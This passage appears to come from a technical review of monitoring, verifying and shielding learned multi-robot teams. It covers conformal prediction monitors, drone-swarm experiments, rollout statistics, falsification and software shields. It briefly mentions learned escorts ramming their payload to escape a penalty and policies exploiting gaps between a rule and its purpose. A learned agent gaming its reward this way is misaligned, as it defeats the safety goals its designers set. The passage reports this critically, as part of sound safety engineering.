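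For STREL rules, the reasoning behind the two variants has a gap that the direct method does not have. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues argue that if every predicate is satisfied at least as well in the real run as in the forecast, the whole formula must be too. This is true if the links and their lengths are fixed, but in their model the lengths depend on the robots' positions.

Suppose a rule requires a drone at a height of 60 m to have another drone no higher than 50 m within 6 seconds of message time, and messages take 0.2 seconds per metre. The forecast puts a second drone 25 m away at a height of 40 m, so a message takes 5 seconds and the rule holds. If the drones are actually 40 m apart at the forecast heights, every predicate still has its forecast value, but a message takes 8 seconds and the rule fails. The position variant could account for this by using the longest links that its radii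 allow, at least for rules with no lower limit on distance. The direct method compares the forecast margin of the whole formula with the true margin, so its errors already include changes in the links.

### The drone-swarm experiment

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues tested these methods in SwarmLab, a drone simulator, with teams of 5, 7 and 10 drones flying past 14 obstacles. Under the rule, drone 1 must stay at least 10 m above the ground, keep clear of the obstacles and reach the goal area by time step 120. At every moment, a drone no higher than 50 m must also be within 6 seconds of message time, because an observer on the ground can contact only low-flying drones.

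The monitor makes its forecast at step 50, using an LSTM trained on 200 runs. The drones aim for a speed of 6 in the calibration runs and 5.9 in the test runs. The allowed failure rate is 20%. Each of 50 repetitions draws 500 calibration runs and 100 test runs. It then measures coverage, the share of test runs in which the true margin is at least the monitor's lower bound.

With five drones, the direct method's coverage fell below 80% without a correction for the shift. In a similar test with an STL rule about a single drone, coverage with the correction was centred above 80%. The position and predicate variants stayed above 80% even without the correction because they are more conservative.

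The next table gives the estimated shift, the resulting rank among the 500 errors, and the online computing time. The times are average seconds per test run and exclude making the forecast.

| Drones | Shift | Rank | Direct method (s) | Position variant (s) | Predicate variant (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.140 | 471 | 0.045 | 3.14 | 0.091 |
| 7 | 0.077 | 440 | 0.065 | 4.95 | 0.129 |
| 10 | 0.145 | 474 | 0.094 | 7.83 | 0.186 |

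The position variant takes 3 to 8 seconds per check because it has to search for the worst position relative to the obstacles, so it is more useful for explaining a warning afterwards than for producing one. The direct method is the fastest online but takes the longest to calibrate before the flight, at 23 to 47 seconds. The predicate variant takes 11 to 23 seconds to calibrate, and the position variant less than 0.2 seconds. For a robot team, it seems sensible to run the direct method continuously and the predicate variant whenever the direct method warns.

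The experiment tests only a mild shift. The target speed changed by less than 2%, which produced a shift of 0.14 in the errors. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues mention drones that deliberately disobey the swarm's controller as another possible cause of shift, but the experiment includes none. The repetitions also overlap, because they all draw from the same 1,000 calibration runs and 500 test runs.

Another test compared three predictors on five drones, with an allowed failure rate of 30% and a shift of 0.217. Coverage with the direct method was 0.78 for the LSTM, 0.69 for a convolutional network (CNN) and 0.87 for a transformer, against a target of 0.70. The transformer made the worst forecasts, and its high coverage came from a large correction that made its lower bounds much less informative. With the position and predicate variants, coverage was 1.00 for all three predictors.

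The CNN's coverage of 0.69 neither refutes the guarantee nor confirms the shift estimate. The monitor used the 460th smallest of 500 errors, which would cover about 92% of runs without a shift. Coverage was 23 percentage points lower, slightly more than the 21.7 points that the estimated shift would explain. The true shift may have been larger than estimated, or the sample may have been unlucky, since chance alone typically moves the result of a single experiment with 100 test runs by about 5 points.

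### Where the bound on the shift comes from

In these experiments, the program estimated the shift by comparing the distribution of forecast errors in the test runs with the distribution in simulation. Before a team goes into service, no such runs exist, so an engineer has to guess the shift or gather real runs first. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues suggest treating the shift as a setting that makes the monitor more cautious.

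The theory assumes a bound on the shift between whole trajectories, but the correction needs only a bound on the shift between forecast errors, which is never larger and may be much smaller. For example, two teams with different target speeds may hardly ever fly the same trajectory but still have similar forecast errors. An engineer with enough real runs to estimate the shift in the errors could also calibrate directly on those runs, and would then need no shift correction for the conditions they cover.

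Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) describe two alternatives in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*. If only the inputs to the predictor change and the engineer knows how much more or less common each input has become, weighting the calibration runs accordingly avoids most of the extra caution. The second alternative, adaptive conformal prediction, needs no bound on the shift. It enlarges the correction when a prediction error exceeds it and reduces it slightly otherwise. But it guarantees the right failure rate only as a long-run average, so the failures could all occur in the few seconds when a threat attacks.

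### What the guarantee says about warnings

The guarantee concerns the lower bound on the margin, so it limits missed violations only indirectly. With an allowed failure rate of 20%, at most 20% of all runs can break the rule after the monitor has given the all-clear. If the team breaks the rule in only 5% of runs, a monitor that never warned would also meet this limit. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the allowed failure rate is well below the rate at which the team breaks the rule. The allowed failure rate must also exceed the shift, so with a shift of 0.14, the guarantee can't be useful for a team that breaks the rule in less than 14% of runs, although the monitor may still give useful warnings.

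Lindemann, Qin and colleagues note that their probabilities are unconditional, so the 80% applies across all runs, not specifically to runs with an all-clear. If the monitor gives the all-clear in only a quarter of runs, up to four-fifths of those runs could still end in a violation. The guarantee also does not limit false alarms.

The 80% is also an average over different sets of calibration runs, so coverage with one particular set may be higher or lower. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues give the distribution of coverage across sets. It implies that, without shift, coverage usually lies between 76% and 84% with 500 runs and between about 69% and 91% with 50. An engineer with 500 runs who wants 95% confidence that a given set provides at least 80% coverage can use the 429th error instead of the 401st.

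A more serious problem for escorts is that the guarantee averages over easy and hard runs. If a threat approaches in one run out of ten, the correction could be too small in all of those runs and coverage could still be 90%. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues explain that coverage cannot be guaranteed for each individual situation without further assumptions. But if there are only a few fixed categories, an engineer can calibrate each one separately. For escorts, this means collecting enough runs with an approaching threat and using only those runs to choose the correction.

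### Checking more than once

The guarantee applies to one forecast at a time fixed in advance, such as step 50 in the drone experiment. A monitor that makes a new forecast with every row has more chances to be wrong. The simplest remedy is to divide the allowed failure rate by the number of checks. For five checks and a total of 20%, each may fail in 4% of runs, so the monitor uses the 481st smallest of the 500 calibration errors. Checking 20 times a second for a minute with the same 20% total would require at least 5,999 calibration runs.

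Allowing for the shift separately at each check makes this worse, because each check's 4% is already less than the shift of 0.14. Subtracting the shift from the total first is better. This leaves 6% for all five checks, or 1.2% each, and the correction is then the 495th error.

A better solution is to treat all the checks as one, as the position variant does with future times. For each calibration run, the program divides the error at each check by the typical error size for that check and keeps the largest result. The 401st smallest of these results, or the 471st with a shift of 0.14, covers every check in the run. This works for any number of checks, although one unusually difficult check can increase the correction for all of them.

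### Threats that react to the escorts

Suppose the calibration runs show H approaching while the escorts keep formation. In service, the monitor issues a warning and E2 moves onto the line. H may then stop, go round or run, but no calibration run shows how H responds to this move, so the new run is no longer exchangeable with the old ones. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) calls this an endogenous distribution shift because the robot's own cautious behaviour causes it. Calibration runs should therefore include the team's response to warnings, but changing that response changes the threat's behaviour again.

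In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) deal with this circularity by changing the robot's plan in small steps. They start with a plan that keeps the robot very far from the forecast positions of other agents. After running it several times, they calibrate on the new data and calculate a less cautious plan. Before using that plan, they add a term to the calibrated error for how much the other agents might change their behaviour in response, then repeat the process.

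The added term is a constant multiplied by the largest change in the robot's controls. Suppose the calibrated error is 0.8 m, and a change of 1 m/s in an escort's speed can move a bystander by at most 2 m during the run. A new plan that differs from the old one by up to 0.3 m/s then needs an allowance of 0.8 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.4 m.

The method works for people who react gradually, like the pedestrian in one of the two case studies, but not for an attacker who waits for a gap and then runs. A tiny change in an escort's position can completely change the attacker's movement, so no constant of this kind exists. The method also fixes all the robot's controls before each run, whereas escorts have to respond to what they see. For hostile threats, conformal prediction is therefore better at warning of a team's own mistakes than at anticipating an attack.

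### Comparison with worst-case reachability

Reachability analysis calculates every state the agents could reach from their current state, and a monitor based on it warns if any of these states breaks the rule. The monitor needs a model of the agents' motion, which may be as simple as a speed limit for each agent. If the model is correct, the monitor never misses a violation within the period it checks. It needs no calibration runs, and it works for threats that react in any way the model permits.

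Its weakness is that it warns about movements that are possible but very unlikely. At the example's top speeds, two escorts can come 4 m closer to each other within a second, and an escort and P can come 3 m closer. To rule out a separation violation for the next second, the escorts would have to be at least 5 m apart and at least 4 m from P. A team that keeps its escorts within 2.5 m of P can never meet this condition, so the monitor would warn in every row.

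The method is much more useful over shorter periods. Distances of 1.8 m between the escorts and 1.6 m between each escort and P are enough to rule out a violation in the next 0.2 seconds. The monitor would then warn only at 3 s and 4 s, when the team is actually close together. A more detailed model, such as one that includes the escorts' limited acceleration or control policy, also reduces false alarms. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues point out that a detailed model is easier to use during a run than when checking all possible behaviour beforehand, because the current state rules out most possibilities.

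| | Conformal prediction | Worst-case reachability |
|---|---|---|
| Needs | a predictor, calibration runs and a bound on the shift | a model that includes every possible movement |
| Guarantee | holds for a chosen share of runs | holds for every run that fits the model |
| Threat that reacts to the escorts | can invalidate the guarantee | covered, if it keeps to the model's limits |
| False alarms | depend on how good the forecasts are | increase quickly with the length of the forecast |

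For the escorts, reachability suits the fraction of a second in which a robot must brake, because a missed violation then means a collision and the set of possible movements is still small. A calibrated forecast is more useful for the few seconds after that, when the robots still have time to change formation, because a worst-case monitor would warn all the time.

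## Judging a learned policy against the rules

A monitor checks one run at a time, but before a team goes into service, someone has to judge its policy over all the runs it may face. Developers usually judge a learned policy by its average return, the total reward it collects in a run, averaged over many runs. This number is readily available because reinforcement learning tries to maximize it, but it is a poor guide to whether a team follows its rules.

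### Why a high return does not mean safety

Return combines rewards for progress and penalties for collisions into one number, so progress can make up for a collision. Suppose the example team earns 100 points when P reaches the exit and loses 1 point per second and 50 points per collision. A team that takes 50 seconds and never collides scores 50. A team that cuts corners, arrives after 40 seconds and has one collision in every ten runs scores 100 − 40 − 5 = 55 on average, so training would favour the team that collides. A larger collision penalty would reverse the order here, but penalties have side effects, as when the New Mexico escorts rammed their payload to escape a penalty.

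Some methods count violations separately from the reward. Zhang, So and colleagues explain in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* that these methods usually keep the mean number of violations below a limit. A mean of 0.1 violations per run can come from one violation in every tenth run or ten violations in every hundredth run. Zhang and colleagues instead define safety as zero violations.

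Averaging hides failures even when the reward measures only safety. In CartPole, a standard test problem, a policy balances a pole on a moving cart and earns 1 point per step until the pole tips too far or the cart leaves its track. A perfect run scores 500. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) selected six policies that averaged at least 490 over 30 runs, then tried to prove that each would keep the pole up from every permitted starting state.

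All six policies passed verification for the first 10 steps, or a fifth of a second of simulated time, which is as far as earlier proofs for such policies went. None passed for 200 steps, and the proof for one reached only step 27. A policy can fail verification and still be safe, because the verifier can report violations that could never happen and sometimes runs out of memory. But for two of the six, König and colleagues also found actual runs that failed before step 200.

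One of those two failed from only 12 of 100 million randomly chosen starting states. A test of 1,000 runs would have about one chance in 8,000 of including such a failure, and that failure would lower the average return by less than half a point. A failure rate that low would be acceptable for many uses, but a near-perfect return looks much the same whether the rate is one in ten million or one in a hundred.

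### A procedure for a team policy

A better method is to run the policy many times and then run the monitors on the recordings. For the example team, this could work as follows.

1. Before training starts, write down the rules and their limits: 1 m of separation, cover for P within one second of H's arrival with no later gap, and arrival at the exit within 60 seconds. Anyone who sets the limits after seeing the results can fit them to the policy.
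2. Decide how to draw scenarios at random. A scenario includes everyone's starting position, P's route and H's behaviour. H might walk past, head straight for P, circle, or wait and then run at a gap. Some of these behaviours should be absent from training.
3. Fix the number of rollouts and run the policy with learning switched off. If the team will have a software shield in service, it should have the same one here. Record the true positions from the simulator, not the escorts' own estimates, at 20 samples a second or more.
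4. Run the monitors on the complete traces.
5. For each rule, report how many rollouts put it to the test, how many broke it and how the margins are distributed. Report separately how often P arrived.

The table shows what such a report might look like for 300 rollouts, using invented results. The margin for arrival is the time to spare.

| Rule | Rollouts that tested it | Violations | 95% upper bound on the violation rate | Lowest margin | Median margin |
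|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | 300 | 0 | 1.0% | 0.04 m | 0.46 m |
| Cover | 60 | 0 | 4.9% | 0.02 m | 0.31 m |
| Arrival in 60 s | 300 | 3 | 2.6% | −4 s | 9 s |

Separate figures for each rule show that this team's weak point is punctuality, which a single score would hide. They also show when a policy keeps the other rules by never setting off.

The margins show how much the clean results depend on good conditions. Suppose five of the 300 rollouts had a separation margin below 0.1 m. They count as successes in the simulator, but if each position may be off by 5 cm in service, a monitor could not confirm that any of the five had kept the rule.

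### What a clean set of rollouts proves

If a fraction p of all rollouts break a rule, the chance that n independent rollouts contain no violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This bound is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 300 clean rollouts it is about 1%. If the true failure rate were above 1%, 300 rollouts would all be clean less than 5% of the time. A hundred clean rollouts give a bound of 3%, and about 3,000 give 0.1%. An engineer would need about 25 million clean rollouts to bound the rate as low as that of the CartPole policy that failed in 12 of 100 million starts.

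Even with a 1% bound on the chance of breaking the rule in each mission, a team that goes on 100 missions could have a 63% chance of breaking it at least once.

Only independent rollouts count as trials in the formula. A one-minute recording at 20 samples a second has 1,200 rows, but 300 such recordings are 300 trials, because the rows within a run depend on each other. If the simulator is deterministic and the engineer uses only ten starting layouts, repeating each layout thirty times yields ten trials, and the bound is 26%. The bound also applies only to scenarios drawn the same way as the tested ones, so distribution shift undermines it as it does a forecast.

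Each bound has its own 5% chance of being wrong. An engineer who wants 95% confidence in all three rules together has to divide the 5% among them, as with repeated forecasts. For 300 clean rollouts, this raises each bound only slightly, from 1.0% to 1.4%.

### Rules that hold because nothing happened

In 240 of the 300 rollouts, H never came within 6 m of P. The cover rule applies only when H is that close, so it held in those rollouts whatever the escorts did. A trace satisfies a rule vacuously when it does so only because the rule's condition never became true.

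The bounds in the table differ because a rollout in which no threat comes close satisfies the cover rule vacuously. Across all rollouts like these 300, the rule fails in at most about 1%. But the escorts had to respond to a threat in only 60 of them, so the failure rate during encounters could be as high as 5%. The 5% bound is the relevant one if the team will work where threats come close on every mission.

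The margins have the same problem. In a rollout without an encounter, the margin of the cover rule is at least H's smallest distance from P minus 6 m, which may be several metres. Including those rollouts would raise the median margin far above 0.31 m, even if no escort did anything useful. The table therefore uses only the 60 encounters.

An encounter may still be a weak test, because an escort may already have been standing on the line between H and P. If P was without cover in only 20 of the 60 encounters when H arrived, the bound on how often the escorts fail to restore cover in time is 14%.

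Sanano and colleagues acknowledge that their method of checking rollouts may not suit rules about events that rarely or never occur in them. The remedy is to add a separate set of scenarios in which H always approaches P. With 300 rollouts of these scenarios and no violations, the bound on the cover rule's failure rate in encounters falls to 1%. If threats come near in 20% of real missions, the rule would fail in at most 0.2% of all missions. Ordinary scenarios would need about 1,500 rollouts to support the same bound.

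### Searching for violations

Random sampling is a slow way to find rare failures. Falsification searches for them, using the margin to measure whether it is getting closer. For the cover rule, a program might vary H's starting position, its speed and when it turns towards P. It runs fifty random scenarios, keeps the five with the lowest margins, and runs several slightly changed versions of each. It keeps selecting and changing scenarios in this way until a margin turns negative or time runs out.

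The margin also helps the search get beyond vacuous runs. While H stays more than 6 m from P, a lower margin can mean that H passes closer to P, so the search brings H closer by lowering the margin. Once H is within 6 m, the margin can become negative only if the escorts are also out of position.

According to Manganaris and colleagues, falsification needs weaker assumptions about the system than proof does, because the search does not have to be exhaustive. Some methods use random optimisation, as in this example. Others use reinforcement learning to train a second policy, in effect an opponent for the escorts, to produce low margins. Still others try to activate as many parts of the neural network as possible, so that the search does not keep testing the same behaviour.

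The failures that a search finds cannot be used to estimate a violation rate, because the search deliberately picks scenarios likely to break the rule. If 40 of its 1,000 simulations break the rule, the violation rate is not necessarily 4%. All 40 may be variations on one awkward approach that random sampling would produce once in a million runs. A search that finds no failures in 1,000 simulations also does not give an upper bound of 3/1,000 on the rate, because that bound requires random, independent scenarios.

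A search also needs limits. The argument that cover keeps P safe assumes a threat no faster than 3 m/s, and if the program could use faster threats, it would soon find violations that no escort could prevent. Engineers can replay each failure found within such limits to see what went wrong, add similar scenarios to the training, and run it again on every later version of the policy. The violation rate should still be estimated from a separate set of random scenarios.

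### Retraining on the results

Sanano and colleagues organise such checks as a loop between regulators and designers. The regulators write the STL rules, run monitors on 100 rollouts and report the results. The designers then change the reward, retrain the policy and submit it again. The regulators need only the traces, so the policy can remain a black box. Besides the racing game, the paper covers a small wheeled robot that has to reach a random goal among obstacles. The table gives the results for five rules and omits the one about leaving the track.

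| Rule | Rollouts that kept it (%), before and after | Sum of margins, before and after | Lowest margin, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car: stay below the speed limit | 30, 83 | −13, 1008 | −12, −10 |
| Car: finish the lap within 1,100 steps | 86, 100 | 86, 100 | 0, 1 |
| Robot: end any sharp turn within 50 steps | 9, 36 | −1.43, −0.45 | −0.03, −0.03 |
| Robot: reach the goal within 800 steps | 18, 54 | −39.6, −13.87 | −1.65, −0.88 |
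| Robot: move away from an obstacle within 50 steps | 45, 67 | 2.05, 10.09 | −0.23, −0.23 |

The designers raised the car's penalty for leaving the track, added a penalty for speeding, and reduced the pressure to finish quickly, which conflicted with both. For the robot, they penalised abrupt changes in turning and raised the penalty for being close to obstacles. After these changes, more rollouts satisfied every rule, but the lowest margin stayed the same for two of the robot's five rules and for the car's rule about leaving the track.

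The sum of the margins is as misleading as an average return. For the obstacle rule, the sum was positive before retraining, although 55 of the 100 rollouts broke the rule. For the speed limit, it rose to 1008 while 17 cars in 100 were still speeding. The lap-time margin appears to be 1 for a car that finished in time and 0 for one that did not, so the sum would only count the cars that finished in time, and failures would not lower it.

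The paper describes the rise from 9% to 36% in rollouts that obeyed the turning rule as a 300% increase, but 64 of 100 rollouts still broke the rule. The car's perfect score for lap time is compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%. That bound applies only to the conditions tested, because all the car's rollouts used one track without opponents and differed only through randomness in the policy's choices. In a real 2.5 m enclosure, the retrained robot reached its goal but turned more often than in simulation, so the simulated result for the turning rule may be too good.

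### Teams that learn within verified limits

Another approach works out which behaviour is acceptable before the team starts to learn. Riley, Calinescu and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Reinforcement Learning with Quantitative Verification for Assured Multi-Agent Policies* with two simulated robots patrolling a six-room nuclear plant. The robots had to visit every room three times without running down their batteries. One room was highly radioactive, and each trip through it carried a risk of damage between 0.03 and 0.07, depending on the route.

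The first step was a small model that recorded only which room each robot was in, how often the robots had visited each room, and the cost of each move. PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities, then searched for a joint plan in which the robots would complete the visits with a probability of at least 80%, keep at least 35% of their battery charge, and accumulate a risk of no more than 0.20. The plan gave each robot two rooms of its own and left two to share. Finally, the robots learned their routes in a more detailed simulator, where they could choose only moves that the plan allowed.

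Over 200 training episodes, the constrained team learned faster and stayed within the risk limits. The unconstrained team needed more than 150 episodes before it completed the visits reliably. Its final policy visited every room and took the smallest possible radiation risk, but broke the battery rule. Anyone who looked only at the task and the radiation would have preferred it to the constrained team's policy. Riley and colleagues point out that their guarantees cover the small model and may fail if that model leaves out something important. It left out travel times and exact routes, though they assumed the longest distance between rooms when calculating battery use.

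Liu and Li (2024), in *Runtime Verification-Based Safe MARL for Optimized Safety Policy Generation for Multi-Robot Systems*, extended the idea to warehouse robots. A model checker searches a model of the robots for a sequence of moves that breaks a rule. If it finds one, a program splits the states involved into finer ones or removes the unsafe ones, and the model is checked again. The robots then learn under a limit on expected cost. Liu and Li call this runtime verification, but the program checks a model of the robots rather than their actual behaviour.

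In the paper's comparison with three other learning methods, the constrained method's score (lower is better) fell from 3 after 10 million training steps to 0 after 50 million. The best of the other methods went from 15 to 7 after 80 million. The proved properties are weaker than these results suggest. One is that the robots' highest possible probability of reaching their target is 1.0, which does not show that the learned policy achieves it. Another is that the robots eventually reach a state labelled "safe" with probability 1.0. Unless the label describes the whole run, robots that start out safe and later collide would satisfy this property.

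### Verifying the policy itself

Rollouts and searches don't show what happens in situations that nobody ran. Formal verification of the policy can cover all of those situations at once. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes checks of a single decision from checks of whole runs.

A single-decision check takes a set of possible observations and tests whether any of them makes the network choose a forbidden action. For example, it can prove that a robot with an obstacle straight ahead never drives forward, as long as sensor noise stays within given limits. The check needs no model of the surroundings, and several mature tools can do it. But in the worst case, computing time grows exponentially with the size of the network. Finding *all* the observations that lead to a forbidden action is harder still. In one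 aircraft benchmark, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while a sampling method found about 90% of the unsafe observations in 0.3 seconds, with a small error.

A policy can pass every check on its individual decisions and still break a rule, because small errors add up over a run. Checking whole runs requires a model of how the world responds to each action, and the number of situations to consider grows quickly with every step. Marzari and colleagues call this growth the main obstacle to such checks.

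König and colleagues check whole runs of policies that are decision trees, which compare one measurement at a time with a threshold. The verifier starts with a box that contains all permitted starting states and cuts it wherever the tree changes its decision, so that each piece has a single action. For each piece, it calculates a new box that contains every state the action can lead to, and it repeats this process at each step. If no box touches an unsafe state, this proves the policy safe for that many steps. However, the boxes are slightly too large, so the verifier can report violations that could never happen.

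When the proof fails, the verifier traces the box where it failed back ten steps, and half of the next training runs start from there. Over 48 training runs, this raised the average number of proved steps on CartPole from 63.8 to at least 92.7. The same loop with ordinary starting states reached 85.2 and took ten rounds to match what the targeted version reached in two. The average return fell from 496 to 423, perhaps because the extra training covered only the first 200 of 500 steps.

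In an easier problem, a car has to get out of a valley within 200 steps. In 53 of 60 attempts, the method produced a policy that succeeds from every permitted starting position, compared with 46 attempts using ordinary starting states. The return also rose. The car has two state variables, while CartPole has four, and most attempts on CartPole ended because the verifier ran out of memory. The example team has 16, counting only the positions and velocities of its four agents.

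It is not yet settled what a verifier should check for a team. Marzari and colleagues count a cooperative team as in violation if at least one agent's own policy can choose a bad action, so a verifier can check the agents separately. They leave open when separate checks are enough, and for the example team they are not. If E1 and E2 are 1.4 m apart, either can safely move 0.3 m towards the other while the other stands still, but if both move, they end up 0.8 m apart, which is too close. Separate checks can also be too strict. An escort that leaves the line between H and P looks unsafe when checked alone, but leaving is harmless if the other escort has just taken its place.

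In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) verified simulated teams of five to seven drones by replacing each drone's network with a simpler decision tree trained to imitate it. They translated the trees into a PRISM model on a 20-by-20 grid and checked 18 properties. The model met 16, including all five about safety. The calculated probability of a collision, meaning two drones in the same cell, was 0.3%, below the 1% limit.

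The trees chose the same action as the networks in 97.9% of the test cases. Over a run of 200 steps, they would still differ on about four decisions per drone, so a proof about the trees does not automatically apply to the networks. Farooq and Iqbal therefore also ran the original networks, and the safety results differed by less than 0.6 percentage points. The evidence connecting the proof to the actual policy comes from a set of rollouts and has the usual statistical limits.

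To keep the model small, the paper checks one pair of drones at a time, represents the other drones with statistics from 1,000 rollouts, and adds up the collision probabilities of all pairs. For seven drones, the sum was 0.41%, close to the 0.38% in the rollouts. The paper puts the possible error at 0.08 percentage points per pair. Seven drones form 21 pairs, so the total error could reach 1.68 points, which alone exceeds the 1% limit. This contradicts the paper's statement that the total collision probability would stay well below the limit even in the worst case.

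The sum also grows with the team because more drones have more chances to collide. With ten drones and a probability of 0.03% per pair, the 45 pairs add up to 1.35%. Farooq and Iqbal attribute this growth to the sum being a cautious estimate, but if the pairs were independent, the true figure would be 1.34%.

### The margin as a training reward

Because the margin measures how well a run keeps a rule, a policy can be trained on it directly. Manganaris and colleagues list uses of this approach for robot arms, drones and multi-agent control. It removes the need to invent a separate reward that may conflict with the rule, but it has two problems.

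The margin depends on the whole run, but most learning algorithms assume that the reward depends only on the present state. In the example, the strict cover rule fails at 2 s with a margin of −0.34 m. The margin of the run can't rise above that however well the escorts behave afterwards, so good cover at 3 s earns no reward. Without the violation, the same positions at 3 s would have helped keep the margin positive.

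Maximising the average margin can also favour the wrong policy. Suppose one policy has a margin of 0.1 m in every run. Another has a margin of 1 m in half its runs and −0.5 m in the other half. The second policy's average is higher, at 0.25 m, so training would prefer it, although it breaks the rule in half its runs. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, give this as their reason for maximising the probability of keeping the rule instead.

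The method translates an STL rule into an automaton with clocks, which keeps a list of the deadlines the run still has to meet. The policy receives this list as an extra input, so it does not need to remember the past. At each step, it earns a reward for the parts of the rule that are satisfied and nothing for a deadline that is pending or missed. The list plays the same role as the obligations in a monitor that rewrites its formula.

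Bozkurt and colleagues tested this on five simulated control problems, each with a single cart or robot. One rule required a chosen part, such as a robot's fingertip, to visit two regions in order and stay within safe limits. The new method soon reached a satisfaction rate of 100%, and policies trained on the margin matched it on only one problem. Another rule also required the part to return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit. The policies trained on the margin then did much worse, even when they could see the last 500 measurements, while the new method stayed at or near 100%. Each evaluation used 100 runs. The paper also reports average margins, but it counts every negative margin as zero, so the averages do not show how badly the runs failed.

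A policy trained on a rule can exploit any gap between the rule and its purpose, whatever form the reward takes. If the training monitor samples once a second, the team may learn to come too close between samples. If the cover rule permits later gaps in cover, an escort may learn to leave them. The final check should therefore sample more often than the training monitor did and include a measure that was not part of the reward, such as the defence margin.

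The check also needs scenarios that were not used to train or choose the policy. Suppose the engineers save 20 versions of the policy during training, and each breaks the separation rule in 1% of rollouts. Each version has a 4.9% chance of completing 300 rollouts without a violation. If the versions' results are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 20 will do so. If the engineers chose that version, its clean record would probably be due to luck. They can use the first set of rollouts to choose a version, but they need a new set to bound its violation rate. If the version fails on the new set and they retrain it, the next check needs another set, because the failed one has become part of the training.

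## Preventing violations: software shields for teams

Retraining can lower a policy's violation rate, but it can't stop a violation that is about to happen. A monitor may warn of the violation, but someone or something still has to act on the warning. A software shield acts automatically by replacing any unsafe action the policy chooses.

A software shield has to treat a state as safe only if the team can still avoid breaking a rule at every later step, not just the next one. For example, two escorts closing at 4 m/s need 2 m to stop. At 2.5 m apart they still keep the 1 m rule but can no longer avoid breaking it, so the shield has to step in earlier.

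### How a software shield is computed

The usual method treats the problem as a game between the team and its environment.

1. An engineer builds a finite model. Each state records where all the agents are and how fast they move. For each joint action, meaning one action per robot, the model lists every state that could follow. There may be several, because H chooses its own movements.
2. A program combines the model with the rule's automaton, so that each state also records what the rule still requires. For the cover rule with one step's delay, the automaton has three states: no cover due, cover due now, and violated.
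3. The program starts with all the states in which no rule is violated. It removes each state in which every joint action could lead outside the remaining set, and repeats this until nothing changes. The states that are left form the winning region. From any of them, the team can keep the rules forever, whatever the environment does within the model.
4. During the run, the software shield permits a joint action only if all its possible outcomes lie in the winning region.

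Suppose an escort drives towards a wall at 3 cells per step and can slow down by 1 cell per step. With 2 cells left, it can slow to 2 and end the next step right beside the wall, so the first pass keeps this state. But with no cells left and a speed of 2, it must move at least one more cell and crash. The first pass removes that state, so the second pass removes the earlier state with 2 cells left. If the escort instead has 3 cells left at the same initial speed, it can move 2 cells, then 1, then stop, so that state stays in the winning region.

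*Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) calls a software shield minimally intervening if it replaces an action only when that action could lead outside the winning region, the set of states the shield can protect. Computing the shield requires only the model and the safety rule, so the policy can remain a black box. But the robot may still drive right up to the edge of the winning region, where a small position error is enough to break the rule, so the engineer has to build that error into the model.

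### Growth with team size

In several tasks in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026), each robot has five actions, such as moving in one of four directions or waiting, so n robots have 5ⁿ joint actions. The number of joint positions grows even faster, as this table shows for a 5-by-5 grid.

| Robots | Joint actions | Joint positions |
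|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 625 |
| 3 | 125 | 15,625 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 9,765,625 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | about 95 trillion |

For five robots, a single pass over the game may have to check about 30 billion combinations of position and joint action. Including speeds, threats and the rule's automaton multiplies this number further. A central software shield also has to receive every robot's state and command all the robots at once.

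Giving each robot its own software shield can forbid more than safety requires. In the earlier example, the two escorts 1.4 m apart break the separation rule only if both move 0.3 m toward each other at once. A central software shield forbids that combination and permits the other three, in which at least one escort holds still. If individual shields allow each escort only actions that are safe whatever the other does, neither may ever move.

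### Computing during the run

Two older methods avoid solving the whole game in advance. *Online Synthesis for Runtime Enforcement of Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Raju, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2019) changes the robots' paths only when it detects a future collision. Robots near each other form a communication group and exchange their next few planned steps. If two plans collide, the lower-priority robot searches for a path around the plans of higher-priority robots. If it finds none, it looks for the nearest free cell, and other robots on the way may have to move too. Only the highest-priority robot never has to give way. A robot's priority drops once it reaches its goal, so each robot gets its turn.

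The table gives some of the paper's results. The best-case and worst-case times each cover all the path changes for one detected collision.

| Robots and grid | States in the central game | Nodes in one robot's search | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 on 5 × 5 | 10¹³ | 30 | 0.09–0.28 |
| 5 on 5 × 5 | 10²² | 50 | 0.2–1 |
| 20 on 50 × 50 | 10¹⁸⁸ | 300 | 1.29–25.8 |
| 50 on 50 × 50 | not given | 750 | 1.67–83.5 |

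The central game for five robots is much larger than the 9.8 million joint positions because its size also depends on how many planned steps it covers. The local search avoids nearly all of this, but 83.5 seconds is still long for 50 robots that look ahead ten steps. In the worst case, each step would have to last more than eight seconds for the new paths to be ready in time. The guarantee of progress is also loose, since a robot may take up to n²ℓ steps to reach its goal, where n is the number of robots and ℓ is the number of steps it looks ahead. For this team that is 25,000 steps.

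The method assumes that robots follow the plans they announce, can always wait where they are, and move on a floor that stays connected if any one link is blocked. Its collision rule forbids two robots from sharing a cell but allows neighbours to swap cells, which real robots could not do without colliding. In a more realistic simulation, Raju and colleagues required robots to stay at least two cells apart, which rules out swaps. Escorts pose another problem because P would lose its priority every time it reached a goal. Giving P permanent priority would be sensible but would invalidate the proof that every robot gets its turn.

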